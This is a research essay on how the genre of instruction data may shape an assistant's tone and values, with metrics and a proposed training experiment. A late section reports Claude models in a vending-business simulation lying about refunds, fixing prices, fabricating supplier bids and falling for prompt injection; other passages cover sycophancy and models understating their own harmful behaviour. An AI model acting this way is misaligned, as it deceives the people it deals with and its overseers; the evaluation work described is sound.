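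The size of this effect depends on the prompt. In a separate analysis of 27 function words, such as "the" and "that", ChatGPT's essays and encyclopedia entries were indistinguishable on the main dimension with one set of prompts but clearly different with another. Even with the second set, they differed less than the human texts did. ChatGPT-3.5 is an old model, but if current assistants also write like Wikipedia by default, forum posts will be much better material for measuring carry-over than encyclopedia articles.

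### Comparing whole collections

If half of a set of converted answers sound like forum posts and the other half like legal notices, their average score might equal the baseline and hide the difference between them. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) therefore compares the variance of texts before and after rewriting. Three models polished 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 scientific papers. The content stayed largely the same, with 87% of meaning-similarity scores above 0.95, so the study could examine changes in style separately.

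Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, use a more general measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two collections across all 67 of Biber's features at once. It starts with a similarity score for each pair of texts:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here x and y are the two texts' lists of standardised feature rates, ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them, and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The score is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for very different ones. For collections X and Y:

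MMD² = average k within X + average k within Y − 2 × average k between X and Y

If the average similarity were 0.60 within the first collection, 0.70 within the second and 0.50 between them, MMD² would be 0.60 + 0.70 − 1.00 = 0.30. If both collections came from the same source, texts would be about as similar between the collections as within them, so MMD² would be close to 0.

The researchers tested seven open models on conversation, academic writing, wikiHow instructions, short stories and BBC news. They described each situation to the model instead of supplying a passage to continue, because a passage already contains the patterns the model is supposed to produce. They compared samples of 600 texts. Two samples of human texts from the same register rarely differed by more than 0.0025, while every model's texts differed from human texts by more than that in every register.

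Conversation was much harder for the models than wikiHow instructions. The ranking also changed with the register. Qwen models came closest to human text in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B came closest in academic writing and wikiHow. A developer who tested a rewriting model on only one genre could therefore misjudge how it handles another.

MMD measures how far apart two collections are but not how they differ, so the researchers also calculated Biber's dimensions. In conversation, for instance, every model's text was less involved than human speech.

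Nieth and colleagues suggest testing instruction data in the same way. A developer could convert forum posts and encyclopedia articles on the same topics into instruction data, then calculate the MMD between the two sets of answers. The MMD between random halves of the forum-derived answers would show how much difference to expect by chance. If the MMD between the genres were no larger than that, the developer would have found no difference in grammar that survived the conversion.

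### Counting hedges and boosters

Word lists are simpler and focus directly on stance. To measure how confidently models explained their moral verdicts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated:

net stance = (boosters − hedges) / words × 100

The boosters include "clearly", "obviously" and "definitely", and the hedges include "seems", "perhaps" and "possibly". The score is the number of boosters minus the number of hedges, per 100 words, so a 250-word answer with two boosters and five hedges would score −1.2.

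The result depends heavily on the list. A short list could easily miss "I'm no lawyer", the strongest hedge in the tenant's reply. It might also count the "Certainly!" that opens many chatbot answers as a booster, although the word expresses willingness to help, not confidence in a claim. It might make the same mistake with "clearly" in "Explain it clearly", where the word describes how to explain something. Developers should check a sample of matches by hand. They should also count hedges and boosters separately, because a text with many of both can have the same net score as a text with none.

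Rewriting models also differ in the words they prefer. Reinhart and colleagues found that both GPT-4o models used downtoners such as "barely" and "nearly" more often than people did, while all the Llama 3 models used them less often. The same forum posts could therefore seem more or less cautious depending on which model rewrote them.

### Using automatic register classifiers

A classifier trained on the CORE labels could estimate how many converted answers still read like forum discussion. Its errors matter most when that share is small, but a developer who knows the error rates can correct for them:

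estimated share = (labeled share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a classifier detects 80% of forum-like answers and mislabels 5% of other answers as forum-like. If it labels 11% of a dataset as forum-like, the estimated true share is (0.11 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 8%. If it labels 5%, the dataset may contain no forum-like answers.

The error rates should come from hand-labeled converted answers, since a classifier trained on ordinary web pages may do worse on rewritten text. Reinhart and colleagues' classifiers usually distinguished human text from a particular model's with 93–98% accuracy, even when the training and test texts came from different collections. But on scientific abstracts, some written by GPT-3.5, accuracy dropped sharply, and classifiers trained on the base Llama models did no better than chance.

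Researchers can also train a classifier to predict the source genre of each converted answer. With four equally common genres, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Higher accuracy on answers it wasn't trained on would show that some trace of the source remains, though the trace might reflect topic rather than register. Limiting the classifier to grammatical features reduces that risk.

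### Comparing datasets with sparse autoencoders

With all these methods, a researcher chooses in advance which features to measure. A sparse autoencoder can help find others. This network breaks down a language model's internal activity into many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept or habit, such as sarcasm or asking a clarifying question.

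Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use these features to compare datasets. A reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes every document, and the autoencoder records which features are active. For each of about 61,500 labeled features, the researchers subtract its frequency in one dataset from its frequency in the other. They then examine the largest differences and have a language model check whether the texts show them.

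One test of the method used answers that a single model had written to the same questions in different tones. A judge model compared the top five features with the known difference, scoring a match as 1 and a related feature as 0.5. The average score was 0.8. Finding differences this way cost between an eighth and half as much as having language models read and compare the texts.

A related method finds features of requests and responses that occur together unusually often. In 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune a model called Tulu-3, Jiang and colleagues found that responses to maths problems often included the phrase "I hope it is correct". They tested the trained model and found that it had learned the phrase and even used it in some answers about programming, especially when the request had several parts and mentioned a character.

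In this case, researchers traced a habit from instruction data to a finished model without knowing what to look for. The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that generated the data, not from a source document. A developer who finds an odd habit in data converted from sales pages should likewise check the conversion prompt before attributing it to the genre.

The method could reveal differences that grammatical counts miss, such as more frequent recommendations to buy. But feature labels can be wrong, and a search through tens of thousands of features will find some differences by chance. Developers should confirm any promising difference on examples they haven't examined.

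### Short answers, Markdown and topic

Nieth and colleagues used texts of about 400 tokens because Biber's features are stable at that length and above. Many training responses are much shorter. The tenant's original reply has 42 words, so one extra contraction raises its contraction rate by about 24 per 1,000 words. With the invented reference values above, that would change its Dimension 1 score by 1.6 points. Combining many short answers from the same genre gives steadier rates but hides differences between individual answers.

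Markdown, the simple markup that assistants use for headings, bold text and lists, can also distort the score. A heading such as "Lease terms" contains nouns but no verb, and a program may read a list without full stops as one long sentence. If conversion turns a forum reply into a bulleted list, the score will probably move towards the informational end even if the remaining sentences haven't changed. Developers can remove the Markdown symbols and any code, score paragraphs and lists separately, and count headings and bullets as features.

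Topic affects grammar as well as vocabulary. Forum threads about deposits recount what a landlord did, while encyclopedia articles on tenancy law name statutes and institutions. Content can affect grammar even within a single genre. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) studied only news in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* to keep genre differences from distorting their comparison. They found that newer, instruction-tuned models used a narrower range of grammatical constructions than older base models, apparently in part because the newer models avoided names, dates and measurements.

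Sparse autoencoders don't solve the problem of separating topic from genre. In a large collection of text, Jiang and colleagues found that question-and-answer features often occurred with software features, because many of the questions came from discussions like those on Stack Exchange. To separate the two, developers need to compare answers on the same topic and use a baseline answer to the same question.

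### Can a grammatical count reveal a value?

Biber designed his dimensions to describe how language varies with the situation, and they don't measure whose interests an answer serves. "You should refinance your loan" and "You should keep your loan" have the same grammatical structure and would score almost the same on every dimension, though following one of them may cost the borrower thousands in fees.

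A source can therefore strongly influence content even when the carry-over ratio is low. The rewritten San Jose article kept its criticism but lost the writer's "I", so on Dimension 1 much of the source would seem to have disappeared. A high ratio can be equally misleading, since an assistant may pick up a forum's contractions and still give the tenant careful advice.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tracked tone and verdicts separately, and their experiment shows that verdicts can change substantially when tone barely does. When they retold forum posts in the third person, the models' explanations became more confident by 0.082 on the net stance scale, less than one extra booster per 1,000 words, but 27.3% of the verdicts about who was to blame changed. A developer who monitored only hedges and boosters would have seen almost no difference.

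## What experiment would show that a source genre changed an assistant's values?

Grammatical counts can't show whether an assistant's values have changed, so a direct test has to compare its decisions. Nobody has published such an experiment, so the design here is a proposal, and the results that illustrate its analysis are invented.

### The crossed design

Researchers would collect forum threads, encyclopedia articles, marketing copy and advice columns on several thousand narrow topics, such as phone batteries or mortgage refinancing. They would keep a topic only if all four genres covered it. Two rewriting models from different developers would then convert each document in two ways:

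- **Response kept.** The response is a passage from the document, with its wording intact.
- **Response rewritten.** The rewriting model writes a new response from the same passage.

For each topic, each rewriting model also writes one request that all four passages could answer. The genres share this request because sales pages might otherwise produce more questions about what to buy. In a separate comparison, researchers could give each document its own request to measure how much the choice of questions adds to any effect of genre.

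Four genres, two conversions and two rewriting models make 16 datasets. The researchers train two base models on each dataset five times with different random seeds, for 160 training runs in total. The seed should change the sample of topics as well as the order of the examples, so that a result doesn't depend on one particular set of documents. About 4,000 examples per run seems reasonable, since Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth training used a similar number. Every run also includes the same general instruction data, so that all the models learn to follow requests.

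The closest precedent is *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025). The paper swapped two instruction datasets between two base models, used three seeds for each combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. A standard measure of how clearly groups separate, with a maximum of 1, was 0.104 for grouping by base model and 0.028 for grouping by instruction data.

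Both figures are low, so neither factor separated the models clearly. Cognitive biases may also behave differently from opinions, and nobody chose the two datasets for their contrasting values. But the result is a good reason to use at least two base models, because a genre might affect one and barely affect another.

### What the controls rule out

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
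| Same topics and requests for every genre | The models learned about different subjects |
| Passages of similar length and accuracy | One genre simply supplied better answers |
| Two rewriting models | The effect comes from one model's way of handling a genre |
| A dataset of answers that the rewriting models wrote without any document | The effect comes from the rewriting models' own habits |
| Rewriting models unrelated to the base models | Hidden traits passed between copies of one model |
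| Two base models | The effect depends on one model's pretraining |
| Several seeds | The difference arose by chance in training |

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared models trained on harmful completions with controls matched on base model, subject area and prompt format. The score for dangerous content rose by 0.175 in the first group and fell by 0.016 in the controls. The matched controls therefore show that subject and format alone explain almost none of the rise.

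Later training needs a control too, because its effect depends on what researchers measure. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. After SFT, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference optimisation. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, however, Parikh (2026) found that SFT mostly left brand recommendations unchanged, while preference optimisation moved them by 11 to 24 percentage points, even though the preference data contained almost no brands.

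Later training could therefore remove or strengthen a genre's influence on product advice without changing its influence on sycophancy. To find out, researchers could put some of the models through identical preference optimisation and repeat the tests.

### One set of facts in four registers

Source texts matched by topic still differ in content. A sales page and an encyclopedia article about the same phone, for example, include different facts and leave out different drawbacks. For a second, smaller set of training runs, writers would remove this difference by expressing the same facts and the same recommendation in all four registers.

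For example, a borrower who plans to move in three years asks about refinancing. The fees are $4,000 and the saving is $100 a month, so the borrower would need 40 months to break even.

- Forum: "I'd probably leave it tbh. $4,000 in fees and you only get $100 a month back, so that's 40 months, and you're gone in 36."
- Encyclopedia: "With fees of $4,000 and savings of $100 a month, refinancing breaks even after 40 months. It is unsuitable for a borrower who moves after three years."
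- Marketing: "Save $100 every month! You'd earn back the $4,000 in fees in just 40 months, so if you're moving in three years, your best deal is the loan you already have."
- Advice column: "You should leave your loan alone. The fees are $4,000, you would save $100 a month, and you will have moved before the 40 months are up."

If models trained on these four sets still made different decisions, register would be the most likely cause. If the difference appeared only with the original documents, it would probably have come from the opinions, facts and omissions in those documents.

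Writers should produce the four versions by restyling one agreed answer rather than writing each from scratch, because restyled replies in *PersonaFactory* kept their content far more often than newly written ones. Two readers who don't know the purpose of the study should then list the facts and the recommendation in each version, and the researchers should discard any set whose versions don't match.

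The control can't completely separate register from stance, because "I'd probably leave it" is a less certain recommendation than "You should leave your loan alone". Marketing copy that tells the reader not to buy is also unusual, and a model may not associate it with a seller at all. A null result would therefore not show that ordinary sales pages have no effect on an assistant's values.

### Scoring five outcomes

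Half the test questions should cover topics absent from the training data. A model that learns to recommend new phones but not new cars may have learned a fact about phones, while one that recommends both has learned something closer to a value.

| Outcome | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stance on contested questions | Neutral requests for essays and other writing about political issues | Shares of supportive, opposing and balanced answers, with refusals counted separately |
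| Hedging against correctness | Questions with known answers | Hedging rate in wrong answers minus hedging rate in right ones |
| Unprompted product recommendations | Practical problems the user can solve without buying anything | Share of answers that suggest a purchase |
| Agreement with a mistaken user | A false objection to a correct answer | Share of correct answers the model abandons |
| Moral verdicts | Personal dilemmas, and requests for practical help with a conflict | Share that blame the narrator, and share with a verdict nobody requested |

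To measure stance, researchers can use *IssueBench* (2025), which provides realistic writing requests and a five-point scale from "pro" to "con". Its developers compared 13 models with human annotators and chose Llama 3.1 70B as the classifier because it almost never mistook a "pro" answer for a "con" one. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained models to express one of 15 values, such as curiosity or privacy, then tested them with IssueBench's prompts, which cover 212 issues. All 15 kinds of training made the models more validating and sycophantic. Researchers should therefore run every test on every model, since training on sales pages might change more than a model's product advice.

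**Hedging.** An assistant that says "I think" more often has changed its tone, but its hedges help users only if they appear more often in wrong answers. The score is:

hedging gap = P(hedge | wrong answer) − P(hedge | right answer)

An assistant that hedges 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones has a gap of 30 points. If forum data raise those figures to 60% and 55%, the assistant hedges far more, but the gap falls to 5 points, and users can learn very little from a hedge about whether an answer is wrong.

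Researchers should calculate the gap separately for each kind of question, because the same "probably" can reflect different levels of confidence in different kinds of task. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it. They then used the average confidence for each hedge to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.11 when the new sentences came from the same kind of task and 0.26 when they came from a different kind.

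Small changes in a question's wording can change which brand a model chooses. Parikh asked 102 models about 42 product categories. When asked to name a running shoe brand, models typically said Nike, but when asked to recommend one, they said Brooks. The brand a model usually named made up 89% of its answers to "name" questions, but only 31% of its choices when it was asked for a recommendation and then a pick. Every model in the proposed experiment should therefore get the same questions, and most of them shouldn't mention buying.

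*Unknown Unknowns* (2026) includes a rubric that could be adapted for a judge model. The rubric covers product mentions disguised as friendly advice and recommendations of a single product without alternatives. It would need another item for suggestions such as "it may be time for a new phone", which promote buying without naming a specific product.

**Agreement.** In SycEval, a common sycophancy test, a challenger disputes the model's answer. *FIGS* (2026) describes four levels of pressure: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, an argument and a fabricated citation. It also criticises SycEval's overall score, which counts a model as sycophantic even when it corrects a wrong answer. Researchers should instead report the share of right answers that the model abandons separately from the share of wrong answers that it corrects.

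The tests should also allow full-length replies. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the two rates rise and fall together when a model doesn't have enough space to finish its reasoning. When it does, the rates diverge and correction becomes the larger effect. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that existing tests also fix the wording of the challenge and the number of turns. A new experiment should vary both.

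The experiment needs more than one test of agreement, because a genre could make an assistant firmer about facts but more flattering to users. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the rate at which models abandoned correct answers fell by 8 to 18 points between the base model and SFT, while social sycophancy, such as validating users' feelings and accepting their assumptions, rose by 27 to 35 points. The base models received a different prompt format, which may account for some of the change.

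*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) provides 22,451 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, with the level of agreement among commenters' moral verdicts. Researchers can compare the share of commenters who excuse a poster, say 70%, with the share of a model's repeated answers that do the same. In a model trained on forum threads, a closer match may be a sign of carry-over from that genre, provided none of the test posts were in the training data. It doesn't necessarily mean the model has better moral judgement.

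Judges can easily lose track of whose conduct they are assessing. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) has them always score the person who asked, regardless of whom the assistant criticises, and allows "mixed" as an answer. Broad categories are also more reliable. Two people who sorted free-form replies for van Nuenen and Sachdeva agreed on 66.1% when there were five verdicts, and on 88.7% when the only question was whether the narrator was at fault.

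### Revealed preferences and multi-turn audits

These tests cover values that researchers expect to change. Two broader methods could reveal others.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, measured which traits a model prefers to show. They gave it two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary request, and a judge model inferred its choice. From 25,000 such answers, the researchers calculated an Elo rating for each of about 150 traits, as chess organisations do for players. If a trait's rating is d points higher than another's, the model should choose it with probability:

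P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A trait rated 100 Elo points above another is expected to win 64% of comparisons between them. Researchers could add traits such as "impartial", "promotional" and "judgemental" and test whether their ratings differ by genre. The method doesn't ask a model to describe itself, but most of the traits concern manner, so a change in ratings would be better evidence about persona than about whose interests the advice serves. Maiya and colleagues also warn that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

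Some habits appear only in longer conversations. A model might give good advice on a phone battery at first and suggest an upgrade after the user complains. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built Bloom to test such behaviour in four stages:

1. A model studies a description of the behaviour.
2. It devises scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. It plays the user, and any tools, in conversations with the model under test.
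4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10.

The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. In a validation test, Bloom distinguished ordinary models from ones instructed to behave oddly for nine of ten quirks. It missed self-promotion because the ordinary model already promoted itself about as often. The proposed experiment could have the same problem if every assistant already recommends products freely, so researchers should check the baseline first.

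The result depends heavily on which model plays the user. For one quirk, increasing pep, the odd and ordinary models differed by only 1 point when GPT-5 played the user, but by about 6 when other models did. Researchers should use the same simulated user throughout and include some fixed single-turn questions, which Bloom also supports. Anthropic has since combined Bloom with Petri, its broader auditing tool, and transferred Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs.

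Models may also notice that they are in a test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) compared Petri's coding conversations with real ones. Giving Petri real system prompts, tools and code raised its average win rate for realism from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating didn't change significantly, which is mildly reassuring, but results from coding audits may not apply to conversations about phones or family quarrels.

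### Can we trust the judges and the models' own accounts?

Most of these scores depend on a judge model. Gupta and colleagues compared 11 judges with human labels on 40 conversations. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and the second best had 0.75. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists known weaknesses of such judges, including sensitivity to the prompt and a preference for long answers and for their own writing.

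Judging errors that are equally likely for both models make a real effect look smaller. If a judge detects 90% of purchase recommendations and wrongly flags 10% of other answers, a true rise from 50% to 55% will look like a rise from 50% to 54%. Errors that depend on register are worse, because they can create a difference where none exists. Suppose an enthusiastic model and a plain one both recommend purchases half the time. If only the judge's false-alarm rate differs, at 15% for enthusiastic answers and 10% for plain ones, the models will appear to differ by 2.5 points.

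Researchers should choose a judge unrelated to the rewriting models, hide the genre from it, and compare its labels with human ones separately for each genre. They could also have a model restyle all the answers in one neutral style, then have the judge label them again. A difference between genres that disappears in the second round may have come from the judge.

Value labels need particular care. When Arora and colleagues had people check a model's labels, the average precision was about 77%, but only 38% for empathy, perhaps because people expect every assistant to be empathetic and notice empathy only when it is unusually strong.

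Questionnaires are a poor substitute for these tests. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. The average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04 when the models had a description of the situation and 0.24 when they had the exact test questions. It was higher still, at 0.28, when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself. The predictions seem to reflect general information about AI assistants more than self-knowledge. The models also understated their own harmful behaviour.

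### A worked analysis

The invented results below come from the 80 runs of one base model. Each figure is the average percentage of answers that suggested a purchase the user hadn't asked about.

| Genre | Response kept | Response rewritten | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Encyclopedia | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Marketing | 30 | 18 | 24 |
| Advice column | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **Average** | **15** | **12** | **13.5** |

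Analysis of variance splits the total variation between runs among its causes. For genre, researchers take each genre's distance from the overall average, square it, add the squares and multiply by the 20 runs per genre:

20 × (2.5² + 6.5² + 10.5² + 1.5²) = 3,220

They do the same for the other factors. The figures for the rewriting model and the seed are also invented.

| Cause | Sum of squares | Share |
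|---|---|---|
| Genre | 3,220 | 67% |
| Genre and conversion in combination | 580 | 12% |
| Seed | 576 | 12% |
| Conversion | 180 | 4% |
| Combinations involving the rewriting model | 140 | 3% |
| Rewriting model | 80 | 2% |

Genre explains most of the variation, but only because of marketing copy. Without that genre, the shares of variation would be very different, so the researchers should also report the differences in percentage points.

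The 12% for genre and conversion together is an interaction, meaning that the effect of genre depends on the conversion. Marketing copy exceeds the encyclopedia by 24 points when the response is kept and by 10 when it is rewritten, so rewriting removes 14 points of the gap. With a seed standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval for this reduction is about 10 to 18 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

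If rewriting reduced the gap to zero, the problem would be limited to pipelines that copy the source's words, such as *FineInstructions*. If rewriting widened the gap, that would support the idea that a recommendation has more influence when it sounds like an assistant's own advice.

### Does anything remain after explicit opinions?

Sales pages may increase recommendations simply because they contain so many. To test this, readers label each training response according to whether it explicitly recommends a purchase. The researchers then fit:

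outcome = a + g + b × E

Here E is the percentage of training responses with an explicit recommendation, b is the effect of one extra percentage point, and g is the genre effect that remains after accounting for E. Genre and E will be closely linked in the original datasets, so the researchers need extra runs that vary E within each genre.

Suppose that raising E from 30% to 70% in marketing data increases the outcome by 8 points. Then b is 8 / 40 = 0.2. If E is 70% in the main marketing data and 5% in the encyclopedia data, explicit recommendations account for 65 × 0.2 = 13 points of the 17-point difference between their averages, leaving 4 points unexplained. An interval of 1 to 7 around those 4 points would suggest that something besides explicit recommendations matters.

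The remaining 4 points may not come from register. Readers may have missed implied advice, and sales pages also leave out drawbacks. The same-facts control is a better test of register because it equalises both. If it shows no difference, the 4 points probably come from the omitted drawbacks or the implied advice.

### How many answers, and how many training runs?

For a comparison of two percentages, the usual sample-size formula is:

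n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a change from 50% to 55%, researchers need about 1,560 independent answers per group. With the imperfect judge described above, they would need about 2,450.

But 1,560 answers from one model precisely measure only that model. Another run on the same data might produce a different model, so the answers are not independent evidence about a genre. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) built five new training datasets to improve a model's score on Greek reasoning questions. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect they had been trying to interpret.

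The variance of a genre's average has two parts:

variance = s²/R + p(1 − p)/(R × m)

R is the number of training runs, m is the number of answers per run, and s is the standard deviation between runs. More answers per run shrink only the second part. The table gives the number of answers needed to detect the same 5-point change with 80% power if s is 3 points.

| Training runs per genre | Answers per run |
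|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | No number is enough |
| 6 | About 4,480 |
| 8 | About 670 |
| 12 | About 250 |
| 20 | About 110 |

The crossed design has 20 runs per genre for each base model, so it could detect this difference in average effects. Comparing genres within one conversion leaves only 10 runs per genre, and an interaction would have to be larger to be detected. If s were 4.4 points, as in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs, detecting the difference would take at least 13 runs per genre, even with an unlimited number of answers. But three runs give only a rough estimate of s, and s varies by outcome. For example, their models' habit of reasoning in Greek was identical across seeds.

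A pilot study should therefore estimate s for each outcome, which doesn't require repeating every condition. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) repeated training for only five of its 54 conditions, pooled the variation between seeds, and looked for differences at least about twice as large as changing the seed alone would produce.

The number of distinct questions also matters, because 100 answers to one question about phones are little evidence of how a model answers questions about loans. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a preliminary test with few questions, in which harmful fine-tuning lowered a model's score by about 18 points, with an interval from 7 to 30. The full test found a drop of 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. The harmful dataset also served as a positive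 control, a change that a working test should detect. In the proposed experiment, the positive control could be a dataset in which every answer recommends a purchase.

### Which results would count for or against the thesis?

Researchers should choose their main predictions before training begins, for example that marketing copy will increase unprompted recommendations and that advice columns will increase unrequested verdicts. Otherwise, with five outcomes and four genres, some differences will look significant by chance. Researchers also need to decide what size of effect matters, and the criteria here use 5 percentage points.

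| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Predicted differences of at least 5 points, on new topics, in both base models and with both rewriting models | Source genre changes values |
| The same differences also appear in the same-facts control | Register can change values without a change in facts or recommendations |
| Differences appear with the original documents, while the control rules out an effect of 5 points | Genre changes values mainly through opinions, facts and omissions |
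| Dimension scores or hedging rates differ, but every value outcome stays within 5 points of no difference | Genre changes tone only |
| Neither tone nor values differ by a meaningful amount, even when the response is kept | The thesis is wrong for this kind of training |

The last two conclusions require narrow confidence intervals, not just a lack of statistical significance. An interval from −4 to +9 points would leave the question open, while one from −2 to +3 would rule out an effect of 5 points in either direction. The positive control must also have worked. If a model trained to recommend purchases in every answer scores normally on the test, a normal score from a model trained on ordinary sales pages doesn't show that the pages had no effect.

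## Can unwanted effects be foreseen and prevented?

The crossed design needs 160 training runs, which few developers could afford for every new dataset. Developers instead have to predict from the data what a model might learn, test for it, and decide what to change. Anthropic faced that decision between two versions of Claude in 2026.

### Business training that made Claude less honest

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents, which try to exploit the model. According to the *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic removed the training for Opus 4.8.

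Opus 4.8 then did much worse on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, negotiates with suppliers by email and sets prices. Its score is its final bank balance. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons.

| Effort setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
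| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Anthropic's explanation is that Opus 4.8 fell for more scams and negotiated less well. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

On the other hand, most of the misconduct disappeared. Recent Claude models had lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 did neither, although it still sometimes fixed prices with competitors. When it turned down an unethical plan, it seemed to do so mainly to avoid the consequences. In one run it rejected collusion as "risky and probably against the rules". A model that reasons this way might behave worse when it predicts no penalty.

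The missing training probably doesn't explain the whole fall in profits. At Max effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at High, so it had to condense its record of earlier events more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects it lost useful information as a result. The profit gap between the two models was about $2,200 at High effort and $7,900 at Max.

Removing the training may also have had a harmful effect outside business. Opus 4.8 was somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack an agent. Anthropic reports that its safeguards close the gap in practice. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi strongly suspects that this happened because the model no longer trained against adversarial agents, but this is his inference rather than a finding by Anthropic.

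Some of the improvement in honesty could likewise have other causes. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was around four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass without comment, but did not attribute this to the missing business training. The two versions also differed in other ways, so only a controlled comparison could show how much removing that training contributed.

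This case involved training in skills and doesn't show that source genre has an effect. The training may not have included any converted documents. Ye and colleagues call it a dataset, but Anthropic mentions it as an example of how it monitors "training environments", a term that usually refers to reinforcement learning tasks. The case does show that training for a useful skill can teach a bad habit, and that removing the training can weaken the skill.

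Deceptive business tactics soon returned in newer models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back toward the earlier models. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had fabricated supplier bids while setting a record average balance of $11,182. These results don't show which training was responsible.

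Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model as the company's most aligned to date on its automated behavioural audit. A model can therefore do well on a broad audit and still have a specific flaw. A developer worried about sales pages should test directly for unwanted recommendations.

### Why tracing a habit is easier than predicting it

Developers often investigate a bad habit with data attribution, which scores each training example by its influence on a behaviour. This works only after someone has noticed the behaviour, and even then it may not fully explain it. After DPO, for example, the open model Olmo 3 began to validate the beliefs of a user who showed signs of psychosis. The highest-scoring example favoured complying with a request, which fits the new behaviour, but the lowest-scoring one favoured refusing. The scores couldn't explain why the model learned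 from the first kind of example and not the second.

In 2026, researchers attempted the harder task of predicting changes in a model's values from the training data alone. They first measured how the values of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model changed during training. Their test had 43,960 requests, each involving an implicit choice between two of 265 values. A judge model rated how strongly each answer favoured or opposed the two values, and the value with the higher rating won. The results gave each value an overall score, like a chess rating.

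The ranking changed most during the SFT that taught the model to be an assistant and during DPO. It changed less during an earlier round of SFT on reasoning, and least during the final reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. The SFT data included safety examples, and the model came to favour cautious values such as age-appropriateness. DPO then moved the model back towards values such as luxury and sexual freedom. Gemini changed little after SFT.

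### Three ways to represent the data

To predict such changes, the researchers compared three ways of representing each training example:

- **Gradients** show the direction in which training on the example would push the model's internal activity.
- **Activation differences** compare the model's internal activity for two responses to the same request. For SFT, these are the dataset's response and the one the model would naturally give. For DPO, they are the preferred and rejected responses.
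- **Text embeddings** come from a separate model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

They also derived a direction for each value from sample answers in the test. The prediction for value k is the average match between that direction and the n training examples:

predicted change in value k = (1/n) × Σ dᵢ · vₖ

Here dᵢ represents example i and vₖ is the direction for value k. The product dᵢ · vₖ is positive when the two point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones. The researchers used the results only to rank the values by how much each would rise or fall. A positive product means little on its own, because vₖ may contain a general component that matches almost any dataset.

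Most predictions were better than chance. Activation differences gave the most consistent results, predicting better than embeddings for DPO but worse for SFT. Embeddings failed to predict that a dataset of faulty code would make some safety-related values less prominent. The requests in that dataset looked like ordinary programming questions, and only activation differences predicted the effect moderately well.

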